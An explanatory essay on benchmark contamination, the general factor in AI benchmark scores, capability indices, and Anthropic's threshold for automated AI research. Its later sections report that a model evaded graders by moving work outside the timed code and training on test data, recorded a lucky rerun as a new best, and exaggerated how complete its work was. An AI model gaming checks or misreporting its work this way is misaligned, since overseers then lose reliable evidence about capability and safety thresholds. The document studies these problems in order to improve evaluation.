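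Open problems are also more familiar than they seem. Mathematicians had published partial results on the cycle double cover conjecture for decades, and all of them could have been in the model's training data. The model's proof was new, but an outsider can't easily tell how much of its method was new.

Training a system from scratch is one way to be sure what it has seen. Chollet and colleagues describe CompressARC, a tiny network that starts with random weights and learns only from the puzzle it is solving. It solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and 4% in ARC-AGI-2. Its designers built some knowledge of grids into its structure, but it has had no practice on other puzzles. A system can therefore solve some ARC puzzles without such practice, though these results don't show how much practice contributed to a commercial model's score.

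An evaluator can also test existing models on the day a new format appears, before developers can train for it. Models tested this way on ARC-AGI-3 scored below 1%. But poor elicitation lowers early scores, since nobody has yet learned how to run a model on the new test. The case of Sol suggests that this can hide a good deal of ability. By the time people have found better settings, developers have also had time to build practice material, so a rise in the score could come from either the settings or the practice.

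Publishing the games makes the problem worse. By the end of July, one system on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* had scored 100% on the public games, at a cost of $2,986. Hidden games stay difficult for longer, and an entrant in the 2026 competition found that results on the public games were a poor guide to the official score. But everyone can study the format of the hidden games too. ARC-AGI-1 stayed hard for AI for about five years, ARC-AGI-2 for less than two, and ARC-AGI-3 for about five months if one counts scores with the provider adapter.

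ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require coming up with new ideas rather than applying known ones. Developers can already tell from the announcement what kind of task to prepare for.

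## The general factor in AI benchmark scores

Language models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, even when the tests seem unrelated. The research organisation Epoch AI ranked models on 17 benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of rankings. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Human mental tests correlate less strongly, at about 0.45 to 0.50 on average (Ilić and Gignac, 2023, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*).

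If benchmark scores correlate because they all depend on one broad ability, researchers can estimate that ability by combining many benchmarks, and training for any single benchmark will have little effect on the estimate. But developers could produce the same correlations by training every model for every popular task.

Suppose a model's score on each benchmark is the sum of two unrelated parts, one that affects all its scores equally and one that affects only that benchmark. If the parts vary by the same amounts on every benchmark, the correlation between any two benchmarks is:

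correlation = shared variance / (shared variance + specific variance)

A correlation of 0.73 means the variance of the shared part across models is about 2.7 times that of the specific part. The calculation is the same whether the shared part is an ability, a training budget or something else.

The general factor could even be the release date. Suppose scores on two benchmarks rise over the years, and this trend alone gives each benchmark's scores a standard deviation of 15 points. Around the trend, the scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 5. The correlation across all models is then 225 / (225 + 25) = 0.90, although it would be zero among models released on the same day. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering a wide range of dates tend to show higher correlations for this reason. It also warns that some of its correlations are based on few models, since it required only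 five in common for each pair of benchmarks.

### How Epoch fits its index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model a single capability score. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method:

score(*m*, *b*) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the capability of model *m*, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark *b*, and α_b is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the result into a score between 0 and 100%. This is the item response curve without the allowance for guessing, applied to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty.

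The researchers had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible combinations. Their program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them together to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty for extreme values. Models tested on both an old benchmark and a new one link the two, so the index can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

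The data don't determine the scale's zero point or its units. Adding the same constant to every capability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, and so would doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope. The researchers therefore fixed the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older common-sense benchmark, at 0 and its slope at 1. For the published index, Epoch AI rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score.

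### One benchmark rises through training

Here is an invented example on the published scale. A model scores 50% on every benchmark it has taken, and all the benchmarks have a slope of 0.1. Its developer then trains it for one benchmark, on which its score rises to 80%, and its other scores stay at 50%. If results from other models have already settled the slopes and difficulties, the best-fitting capability is the one that predicts the model's average score. With four benchmarks, the average rises to 57.5%, and the index rises by:

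ln(0.575 / 0.425) / 0.1 ≈ 3.0 points

The same calculation gives these results for other numbers of benchmarks:

| Benchmarks taken | Benchmarks trained for | Rise in the index |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 40 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 40 | 10 | 3.0 |
| 40 | 40 | 13.9 |

Adding benchmarks to the index helps only if the developer hasn't also trained for them. Training for ten benchmarks out of 40 raises the index as much as training for one out of four. Training for all 40 raises it by 13.9 points, more than two-thirds of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, even if none of the improvement extends to other tasks.

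The index also depends on how questions are grouped into benchmarks. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves gives it nearly double the weight. If the trained benchmark in the first row counted as two, the index would rise by 4.9 points instead of 3.0. For the same reason, several benchmarks that test nearly the same skill can have too much influence on the index.

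Training for only one benchmark out of 40 is easy to spot, because the index predicts a score of about 51% on that benchmark and the model gets 80%. Ho and colleagues found smaller mismatches of this kind in real data. Claude models beat their predicted scores on SWE-bench Verified, the programming test, and several fell short on GeoBench, which uses images, while Gemini models beat their predicted scores on GeoBench. The researchers call this weak evidence that the companies optimise for different things. But if a developer trains equally well for all 40 benchmarks, the index predicts 80% on each one and there is no mismatch.

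Epoch AI acknowledges that the index can overestimate the capability of models whose developers optimise for benchmarks. It sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. If so, the true capability gap between open and proprietary models is wider than the gap in their index scores.

### The deep and contingent readings

Greg Burnham offers two explanations for the correlations between benchmark scores in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025). In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise that ability, and if they succeed, the model improves at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and each takes its own work to improve. Developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do many things.

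The early history of language models supports the deep reading. Developers trained them to predict the next word in largely unselected web text, and they overtook specialised systems at one language task after another. The index can also predict results that aren't part of it. Ho and colleagues compared it with METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes about half the time. Capability scores accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. This is the expected result if all the benchmarks reflect one ability. But METR's tasks mostly involve software, which developers train for heavily, and both measures rise over time.

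Burnham illustrates the contingent reading with AlphaGo, which was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else. Developers also spend heavily on specialised training material, such as practice environments for particular industries, which they would have little reason to do if any good training improved everything. On this reading, the shared part in the formula is the developer's resources. A company with more computing power, data and staff can do better at each of forty separate skills, so its models will lead on most benchmarks even though no single ability explains the lead.

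Models can keep improving across benchmarks whether the general factor reflects a shared underlying capability or developers' separate work on many tasks. In the second case, developers have to work on each improvement separately, and a high index score is weak evidence of how a model will perform on a task that no developer has prepared for.

### The Claude-like component

Burnham looked for differences between models that a single general score misses. He used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, then the sum that captures the most of what remains, and so on. The first component accounted for about half the variation. All its main weights were positive, between 0.19 and 0.30, so it was close to a simple average of the benchmark scores.

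The second component had positive weights on tests of office work and computer use, such as The Agent Company (0.42) and OSWorld (0.35). It had negative weights on a video test (−0.35), a visual physics test (−0.28) and the hardest tier of FrontierMath (−0.26). A colleague recognised the pattern as Claude's. The five models with the highest values on this component were all Claude models, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI.

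Burnham thinks this is a bit of evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding and on tasks in which a model works with some independence, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. He says the evidence isn't very strong, since the second component was barely larger than one would expect from random data of the same shape. He considers the spending on specialised data potentially stronger evidence, though not conclusive, because training on that data might still generalise well.

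Some contrast between strengths and weaknesses was bound to appear in the second component, because the first component's weights are all positive and the second must therefore have both positive and negative ones. Burnham also filled in missing scores from the five most similar models, which may have made models from one company look more alike than they are. The pattern comes from models of 2024 and 2025, so it may not hold for newer ones.

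### One factor or several

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) applied factor analysis to the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. Unlike principal component analysis, factor analysis sets aside the part of each score that is specific to one test. The researchers found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word in ordinary text). The factors correlated with one another at 0.22 to 0.51 and together accounted for 82% of the variation.

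In the same study, instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests, tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at language modelling (−0.50). If a single ability determined all the scores, instruction tuning shouldn't go with higher scores on one factor and lower scores on another. But 29 models from a few companies are a small sample, and the factor model fitted the data poorly, with a comparative fit index of 0.70 when researchers usually want at least 0.90.

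With more models, a single factor tends to dominate. Ilić and Gignac analysed 591 models, which remained after they removed near-duplicates from 3,862 on a public leaderboard. They used 12 tests chosen to represent four kinds of human ability, including reasoning and specialised knowledge. One general factor accounted for about 66% of the variation in scores, and they found only one narrower factor, which combined specialised knowledge with reading and writing. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks, with every benchmark loading above 0.76. The researchers took this as support for a general capability, but also as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing.

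Analyzing individual questions can give a different result. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) uses three factors because that number gave stable results when the data was split at random. Each factor lined up with one benchmark. The paper names them quantitative reasoning (GSM8K), procedural common sense (HellaSwag) and misconception resistance (TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions). A factor that consists mostly of one benchmark's questions could just as well reflect skill with that benchmark's format or training for that benchmark.

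*AI Cartography* (2026) describes a bifactor model, which can separate some of these influences. For a question *i* in benchmark *b*:

xᵢ = λᵢg + κᵢs_b + eᵢ

Here g is a general factor that affects every question, and s_b is a factor that affects only questions in benchmark *b*. λᵢ and κᵢ are the question's loadings on g and s_b, and eᵢ is the remainder. The model assumes that g and the benchmark factors are uncorrelated. If a developer trains for GSM8K alone, the gain should mostly appear in the GSM8K factor. If it trains for every benchmark, the shared part of the gain will appear in g.

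### Ability or achievement

Ilić and Gignac ask whether their general factor reflects ability or achievement (what a test-taker has already learned to do). Gignac and a colleague had earlier defined artificial intelligence as a system's "maximal capacity to complete a novel standardized task". The word "novel" matters here because a high score on a kind of task the model has practised shows achievement, and may show nothing about how the model would handle a new kind.

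A general factor can't be used to tell whether benchmark gains reflect task-specific training or transferable capability, because measures of achievement also correlate. The correlations that led Spearman to propose g included marks in school subjects such as classics and French, which depend heavily on teaching. A pupil with good teachers in every subject may do well in all of them without being unusually quick to learn. Similarly, a model whose developer bought good training data for every task may do well on all of them without being unusually good at new ones.

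For this reason, the researchers call their factor "artificial general ability" rather than "artificial general intelligence". The second term also usually means human-level intelligence, whereas a general factor describes how benchmark scores correlate and can exist among weak models as well as strong ones.

### Model size and release date

Kearns argues that the general factor is mainly a proxy for model size. He analysed 4,395 open-weight models on 19 kinds of puzzle from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. One factor accounted for 72% of the variation the puzzles shared, and parameter count explained 47% of the differences between models on that factor.

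But size leaves much of the pattern unexplained. When Kearns removed its effect on each kind of puzzle, the average correlation between puzzles fell only from 0.64 to 0.48, about the level found in human mental tests. He also fitted a statistical model that included size and allowed scores to rise along an S-shaped curve. No single factor dominated in that model, and the three largest accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. Kearns concludes that the general factor was illusory. However, when he kept the curve but left out size, the figures were almost the same (41%, 37% and 14%), so the dominant factor seems to have disappeared because of the curve rather than size.

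Even a perfect correlation with size wouldn't rule out a general ability, because size might produce that ability by helping networks learn almost everything better. Kearns notes that his analysis can't establish causes.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, instead removed the effect of release date by subtracting each benchmark's trend over time. For 19 models with scores on five well-known benchmarks, the first principal component accounted for 90% of the variation before this adjustment and 77% after it, and all ten correlations between benchmarks stayed positive. The tendency for newer models to be better therefore does not fully explain the general factor.

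Krakauer also argues that the factor has weakened as companies specialise. The first component accounted for 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among those released in the following six months. Each figure comes from only seven models. In samples that small, unrelated scores would produce a first component above 58% one time in twenty. The share fell further, to 64%, on four of the benchmarks, but that figure comes from only four models. Krakauer acknowledges that the samples are small and that his tests didn't confirm a second factor.

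His evidence for trade-offs between skills is also weaker than it looks. After he removed the first component, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were negative, and the average was −0.24. The component gave nearly equal weight to all five benchmarks, so what was left of each model's scores had to add up to about zero, and a model above its general level on one benchmark had to be below it on another. With five benchmarks and equal remaining variances, the average correlation must then be −1/4, even if there is no trade-off. Some individual pairs may still be informative, such as MATH and the science test GPQA, which kept a positive correlation of 0.59.

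### What an unusual benchmark would add

Controlling for model size and release date rules out two simple explanations for the general factor, but it doesn't rule out broad training. A company that trains for every task at once will raise all its scores relative to other models of the same size and release month. Researchers could also control for each developer's training effort if they could measure it, but companies rarely publish what they trained for.

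Burnham suggests finding an uncontaminated benchmark that measures something unusual and comparing scores on it with the general component. Like the anchors in a test of measurement invariance, it would be useful because developers hadn't trained for it. Models with high general scores should do well on it in the deep world, but those scores should predict its results much less well in the contingent world.

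He sees two difficulties. Outsiders can't be sure which tasks are unusual for a model, which is also a problem for ARC-AGI-3. And benchmarks get more attention when the top models do badly on them, so a collection of famous "unusual" tests would make models look narrower than they are.

The correlation would need careful interpretation too. It could be low because the test was so hard that every model scored near zero, or high because the companies with the broadest training happened to have covered something similar. The estimate would also be rough. With 20 models, an observed correlation of 0.7 is compatible with a true one from about 0.37 to 0.87.

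Comparisons between finished models can't isolate the cause of a benchmark gain, because their developers changed many things at once. Training copies of one model differently is a more direct test. Such experiments, so far mostly with small models, have found both transfer and losses, which fits neither purely task-specific nor purely transferable gains.

### A scale without equal steps

Even if a single general ability exists, the index may not show how much it has grown. Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Gregory Lewis (2026) argues that no existing measure of AI capability is an interval scale, on which equal steps are equal amounts, as with degrees Celsius. Lewis attributes the spacing of ECI scores to the curve Epoch chose to connect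 capability with benchmark scores.

Suppose three successive models score 50%, 70% and 90% on a benchmark with a slope of 1. On Epoch's S-shaped curve, capability rises by 0.85 units and then by 1.35, so progress has sped up. On a straight line, the two gains are equal. Both shapes fit the data about equally well. Lewis cites a comparison by Ho and colleagues in which the S-shaped curve explained 86.4% of the variation in scores and a straight line with a floor and a ceiling explained 86.8%.

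Ho and colleagues also give a formula for converting capability scores into time horizons, in which equal increases in capability multiply the time horizon by the same factor. On their scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60, o1-mini 2.16 and GPT-5 2.65, so o1-mini is about halfway between the other two. By the formula, o1-mini can handle tasks about 8 times as long as GPT-4 can, and GPT-5 tasks about 48 times as long, so o1-mini's time horizon is only about 15% of the way from GPT-4's to GPT-5's. Both comparisons come from the same scores, and neither shows which scale is proportional to capability.

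Lewis considers the choice of curve a fairly minor problem, since a model's ECI correlates at about 0.97 with its simple rank. He is more concerned that benchmarks change along with the models. Ho and colleagues estimated that capabilities grew by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.69 afterwards. Companies began releasing reasoning models later that year, and researchers were creating many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. Lewis found that benchmarks from 2024 onwards separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. If the new tests concentrate on what the new models do best, the index can rise faster even if broader ability doesn't.

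METR's time horizons began growing faster at about the same time, but this may not be independent confirmation. METR's test also combines short, simple tasks with longer ones that Lewis thinks separate models more sharply, so the same distortion could affect both measures. Lewis calls his case far from conclusive, because a real acceleration would fit the data too.

Lewis accepts that benchmarks can roughly rank models, since a model with a higher score is probably better at the underlying skill. Task-specific training can distort even this ranking, as the changes in rank after equal practice showed. A ranking is also not enough to show that progress has accelerated, because that requires comparing the sizes of successive improvements. Anthropic's own version of the index, AECI, has the same limitation.

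## Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. The danger is a feedback loop in which each model helps build the next one faster. One of the two ways to cross the threshold depends on how fast models' general capability is rising, which the company measures with AECI, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Because the index is calculated from benchmark scores, training for benchmark tasks can directly affect a safety decision.

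### Two ways to cross the threshold

In version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from July 2026, Anthropic treats the threshold as crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost (within a factor of five), or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably involve the automation of AI research.

The second case has two conditions. First, the company must observe or expect capabilities as a whole to improve at double the normal rate. "Normal" means both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen, over at least three generations of models, without significant help from AI. Second, much of the doubling must plausibly come from automation rather than extra staff or computing power, so that the trend would probably lead to further acceleration.

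Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of progress in one. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, their combined effect grows 9-fold, so a year at double the rate would bring 81-fold growth (9 × 9). Doubling each researcher's output is not enough to double the rate, because progress also depends on computing power. The policy's earlier wording could refer to doubling either the rate of progress or researchers' output, as Anthropic (2026) acknowledged when it clarified the point in April.

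The July version also clarified that the threshold is crossed only if the overall rate of progress rises, however much AI contributes to it. Suppose progress led by people slows from 14 index points a year to 7 as the easy ideas run out, and AI tools bring it back to 14. AI has doubled the rate compared with what it would have been, but the threshold isn't crossed because the overall rate hasn't risen. Anthropic reasons that such a trend could well continue steadily instead of accelerating. Using the overall rate also makes the threshold easier to measure, since nobody has to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI. However, a company could come to depend on AI for half of its progress without crossing the threshold.

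### AECI and the slope ratio

AECI uses the same kind of curve as Epoch AI's index to turn many benchmark results into one score. When Anthropic introduced it in April 2026, with Claude Mythos Preview, it drew on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. To follow its own progress, the company counts only models that set a new high, each at its best settings. It then picks one of these models as a breakpoint and fits one straight line to the scores before it and another to the scores after it:

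slope ratio = points per year after the breakpoint / points per year before it

Suppose four models released six months apart score 140, 147, 154 and 164. With the breakpoint at the third model, the slope is 14 points a year before it and 20 after, so the ratio is 1.43. Moving the breakpoint to the second model lowers the ratio to 1.21, because the best-fit line through the last three scores rises by 17 points a year.

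The choice of breakpoint mattered much more for Mythos Preview. Anthropic tried three breakpoints and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3, a range that includes the policy's threshold of 2. With the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. With the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4.

Opus 4.6 came out only two months before Mythos Preview, and over so short a period the release date greatly affects the annualized rate of improvement. A rise of 8 points in two months is 48 points a year, or 3.4 times a baseline of 14. If a company releases the same model two months later, the rate drops to 24 points a year, or 1.7 times the baseline.

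Anthropic considered the selection of benchmarks its greatest uncertainty, because another reasonable selection could make Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker. Most of its benchmarks were also too easy for the model, which made the score less precise. The company refitted the index at each past release date, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend. This is a good test for statistical false alarms, but it can't show whether an index point represents the same amount of progress at 160 as at 140. Lewis raised that objection to the original index, and it applies equally to a ratio of slopes.

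### Four reasons for not counting the jump

Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview hadn't crossed the threshold, though with less confidence than for any earlier model. It accepted that its rate of progress had increased but gave four reasons for thinking that AI hadn't doubled that rate.

The most direct was that people had made the advances behind the jump. The company interviewed those involved, who confirmed that they had no significant help from the AI models of the time. It gave outside reviewers more detail but kept the advances secret, so the public has to take its word. Interviews are also better for finding out whether an AI had a decisive idea than for measuring many small time savings across a large staff.

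The timing was also wrong. The rise up to Mythos Preview could reflect only help from earlier models, because Mythos Preview hadn't yet contributed to a successor. This is correct, but it makes the slope ratio a late warning, because by the time a model's effect on research appears in the index, the company has been using that model long enough to build another.

Anthropic also argued that productivity doesn't translate directly into progress. In a survey, technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them, on average (geometric mean), about four times as productive as they would be with no AI. Anthropic calculated that this would less than double overall progress, and that a doubling would take an effect roughly ten times as large. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a less reassuring estimate, that a true fourfold speed-up of research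 labour would make progress 1.75 times as fast.

A simple formula shows how far apart the two estimates are:

progress multiplier = (productivity multiplier)ᵏ

If it takes a 40-fold gain in productivity to double progress, *k* is about 0.19, and a fourfold gain multiplies progress by only 1.3. If a fourfold gain multiplies progress by 1.75, *k* is about 0.40, and a 5.6-fold gain doubles it. Redwood Research's author thought it very unlikely that the models were speeding up labour fourfold, and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, also suspected that the staff had overestimated the speedup. So the conclusion may well be right, but it depends more on doubts about the survey than on the calculation.

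The last reason was that when Anthropic followed up on early reports of breakthroughs by the model, it found that each contribution was real but smaller than first reported. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out a plan that a person had specified. Anthropic noted that this check was biased because it covered only positive claims and would have missed contributions that nobody had noticed.

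All four reasons concern what caused the gains, not whether the gains extended beyond the kinds of task in the benchmarks. A reader who accepts all four still doesn't know how much of the jump was transferable capability.

### A one-time shift

Anthropic could use later models to check whether progress had permanently sped up. Mythos Preview had scored 5.8 points above the old trend line. Claude Opus 4.7, which followed soon afterwards, scored about one point above it. Opus 4.7 didn't set a new high, so it didn't count toward the slope ratio. In June, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version of the same model with more safeguards. It judged Mythos 5's research capabilities to be on the expected trend.

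Anthropic gave these scores in September, in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1:

| Model | Released | AECI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 159.46 | 156.30 to 165.46 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 160.73 | 157.35 to 167.11 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | 161.98 | 158.20 to 169.00 |

The company now described the jump at Mythos Preview as a "one-time event" that had raised the trend line without making it steeper. The scores support this. They rose by 2.52 points in 12 weeks, or about 11 points a year, which is slower than before the jump.

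But the intervals are wide. If the errors in the first and last scores were independent, the 95% interval for the yearly rate would run from about −20 to 42 points. The errors are probably correlated, since the models took many of the same benchmarks, but even with a correlation of 0.5, the upper end would be 33 points a year, more than double a baseline of 14. The data fit a one-time shift best but don't rule out a doubled rate. Small differences between models also mean little. When Anthropic released Opus 5, it did not consider the model more capable overall than Fable 5, yet Opus 5 scores 1.3 points higher on the index.

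Separating one-time shifts from changes in slope makes sense for a threshold about feedback loops, because a loop should keep speeding progress up. But the distinction is hard to maintain if the shifts recur. With a baseline of 14 points a year, two shifts of 6 points each in one year would raise that year's gain to 26 points, nearly double the baseline.

### Task tests and staff judgement

Anthropic once had a more concrete test, a set of research tasks that a program could score. The tasks could only show that a model was below the threshold, since a model that failed them probably lacked skills that real research needs. Mythos Preview passed nearly all of them. On one task, it made code for training a language model run 52 times as fast, and Anthropic equated a fourfold speed-up with four to eight hours of human work. It missed only one of the three marks set at 40 hours of work, scoring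 77.2% on a compiler task where the mark was 90%. Anthropic stopped counting these results towards its decision, and by September it had stopped running the tests.

Passing these automatically scored tasks is weak evidence that a model can do research. Developers can also use such tasks for reinforcement learning, so a high score may reflect task-specific training. It may also come from cheating. In one test, Mythos Preview moved the work outside the section of code that the grader was timing, and in another it trained a forecasting model on the grader's test data. Anthropic excluded these attempts from the scores.

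Without the task tests, the decision rests mostly on the judgement of staff. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the main evidence for Opus 4.6 in February 2026 was a survey of 16 employees. METR found the company's case inadequately supported. Two months later, Anthropic asked 18 employees about Mythos Preview. One thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three more months of work on the software around it. The company suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, as had happened with the previous model, but it didn't do so. The respondents were few and had a stake in the result, and re-examining only the answers that suggest a model has crossed the threshold would make the survey less useful.

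The company's examples of failure are more informative. When asked to make a program faster, Mythos Preview finished its improvements and then ran about 160 more experiments, mostly rerunning identical code to get a lucky measurement. It recorded 7.473 microseconds as a new best, although the program typically took about 7.58 and a competent researcher would know that this was not an improvement.

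Anthropic reported milder weaknesses of the same kind in Mythos 5.1. The model often stated guesses as facts when it could easily have checked them, exaggerated how complete its work was, or ignored important instructions. The company gave more weight to its months of experience with such problems than to any score. That experience covers real research, which no benchmark does, but outsiders can't examine it.

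### CoBench

Anthropic built a new benchmark, CoBench, from engineering problems its staff had solved. The model receives Anthropic's code, logs, internal messages and documents as they stood on a past date, and has to find the root cause of a problem from that time. Another model then compares its answer with the cause the engineers found. Anthropic believes a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%.

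No model had come close to the threshold by August. In that month's risk report, Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and an unreleased model called Model 2 scored 62.8%, according to *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by the blogger thezvi. In September, Mythos 5.1 did somewhat better than Mythos 5 and slightly worse than Opus 5 on a slightly larger set of problems.

These scores call for caution because Mythos 5.1 scored lower than Opus 5, even though staff found it somewhat more useful for this kind of work. Anthropic thinks Mythos 5.1 may have scored lower because it ran shorter investigations, in which case the test didn't elicit its full capability. Anthropic doesn't think the effect was large, and a score more than 20 points below 85% leaves some room for error.

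CoBench is harder to prepare for than a public benchmark because outsiders don't have the answers. But Anthropic does, and it has a strong incentive to train its models to work on its own code. Such training would raise the score without necessarily making a model better at choosing research questions, which CoBench doesn't test. CoBench also includes only problems whose causes somebody eventually found. A high score would therefore be poor evidence that a model could replace researchers, though a low score from a properly run model is good evidence that it couldn't.

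Model 2, which Anthropic planned to use only internally, scored 12.5 points higher than Mythos 5 on CoBench but only 1.5 points higher on AECI. thezvi equates the AECI lead with about a month of progress. He guesses that Anthropic hadn't given Model 2 many of the general skills that a public product needs. If so, a company could build a much better research assistant and see little change in the index it uses to watch for automated research.

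### METR's tests of Mythos 5.1

METR tested Mythos 5.1 for ten working days before its release. METR also had the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire, an interview with an Anthropic researcher, and one source it couldn't disclose. Anthropic published the findings in its September system card.

METR ran three tests of its own. Budget NanoGPT Speedrun is a restricted version of a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. In Sunlight, a model carries out open-ended research and writes a report. The third test uses a dataset of conceptual arguments that people have rated. Mythos 5.1 generally did better than public models on all three, and it did markedly better than Fable 5 and Opus 5 on the speedrun. It performed below expert level on the other two, which need the most judgement.

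METR thought it plausible that the models' training had been optimised for tasks like the speedrun, but presented no direct evidence of this. A developer could easily train models on such tasks, because anyone can read about past entries to the original competition and the training time provides a clear reward for reinforcement learning. Anthropic could check whether this happened by comparing its training tasks with the speedrun, or METR could set a contest with an unfamiliar goal, such as training a different kind of network under different limits.

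Practice would weaken the inference from the speedrun to research as a whole, but the result would still be relevant. A model that has learned to speed up training runs can do so in a real laboratory, even if it is no better at anything else. METR called the result consistent with an above-trend rise in specific capabilities that matter for AI research.

METR based that inference on an idea much like factor loadings. It believes real AI research depends more than benchmarks do on foresight, prediction and finding one's own sources of feedback. Suppose skill at clearly scored tasks has a weight of 0.9 in benchmark performance and 0.3 in real research, while research judgement has weights of 0.1 and 0.7. If skill at clearly scored tasks rises by two standard deviations and judgement stays the same, benchmark performance rises by 1.8 and research performance by 0.6.

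METR concluded that Mythos 5.1 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks, but would still speed researchers up noticeably. It called this assessment preliminary and did not set out to check compliance with Anthropic's threshold. Its view of the model's judgement matched the interviewee's impressions, but those don't provide independent confirmation because they came from the developer. The tests covered one model in one month. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists an evaluation of a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September.

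### Training that affects every benchmark

AECI's error bars come from refitting the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. If a few unusual results determined a model's score, the score would vary a lot between refits. But refitting can't detect a distortion that all the benchmarks share.

Suppose the index were a simple average of 50 benchmarks, and training for specific tasks raised every benchmark by 4 points while general ability stayed the same. Any 40 of the benchmarks would show a rise of exactly 4, so the error bar would have no width, although the true rise in ability is zero. Now suppose the developer trained for only ten of the benchmarks and raised each by 20 points. The average would still rise by 4, and most random sets of 40 benchmarks would show a rise of between 3 and 5, so zero would again be well outside the error bar.

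The refits also understate ordinary sampling error. For a simple average, the spread of results from random 80% subsets is only half the standard error calculated by treating the benchmarks as a sample from a larger pool. Anthropic describes its intervals as percentiles of the refits and does not mention correcting them. If the same arithmetic roughly holds for the index, the intervals should be about twice as wide, and the yearly rates above are even less certain.

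Anthropic also removed whole families of benchmarks to see whether the slope ratio changed. This is a better check because it could reveal heavy training for one family, such as coding tests, but it would still miss training spread across all the families.

A constant amount of inflation does no harm to the ratio. If practice adds 5 points to every model's score, the slopes stay the same. The ratio goes wrong when the contribution of training changes over time, or when it adds steadily to both slopes. These invented examples are in index points per year:

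| | Earlier period: ability + training | Later period: ability + training | Measured ratio | True ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training increases | 14 + 2 | 14 + 16 | 1.88 | 1.00 |
| Training adds the same each year | 10 + 6 | 20 + 6 | 1.63 | 2.00 |
| Training has nothing left to add | 10 + 6 | 20 + 0 | 1.25 | 2.00 |

In the first row, the index shows the growth rate nearly doubling even though ability has grown at a constant rate. In the other two, ability has begun to grow twice as fast, but the index shows a much smaller speedup. The last row is plausible for a company whose models already do about as well as they can on the tasks it trains for. The index could also understate the speedup if a company moved its effort from skills that benchmarks cover to skills that only its researchers need, as thezvi suspects of Model 2.

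A developer can correct for this more easily than outsiders can. It knows which benchmarks resemble its training tasks, so it could calculate a separate slope for the benchmarks that don't. These benchmarks would serve as anchors, as in a test of measurement invariance. They would need to be hard enough for the newest models, and Anthropic has already found that few benchmarks are.

### Pretraining loss as a second gauge

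Another measure of progress, a base model's pretraining loss, doesn't depend on question formats. It is the model's average error in predicting the next token, so lower is better. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69, and one that gives 60% has a loss of 0.51. Zhang, Da and colleagues used almost the same measure to look for signs of GSM8K in training data, but with the opposite sign and averaged over characters instead of tokens.

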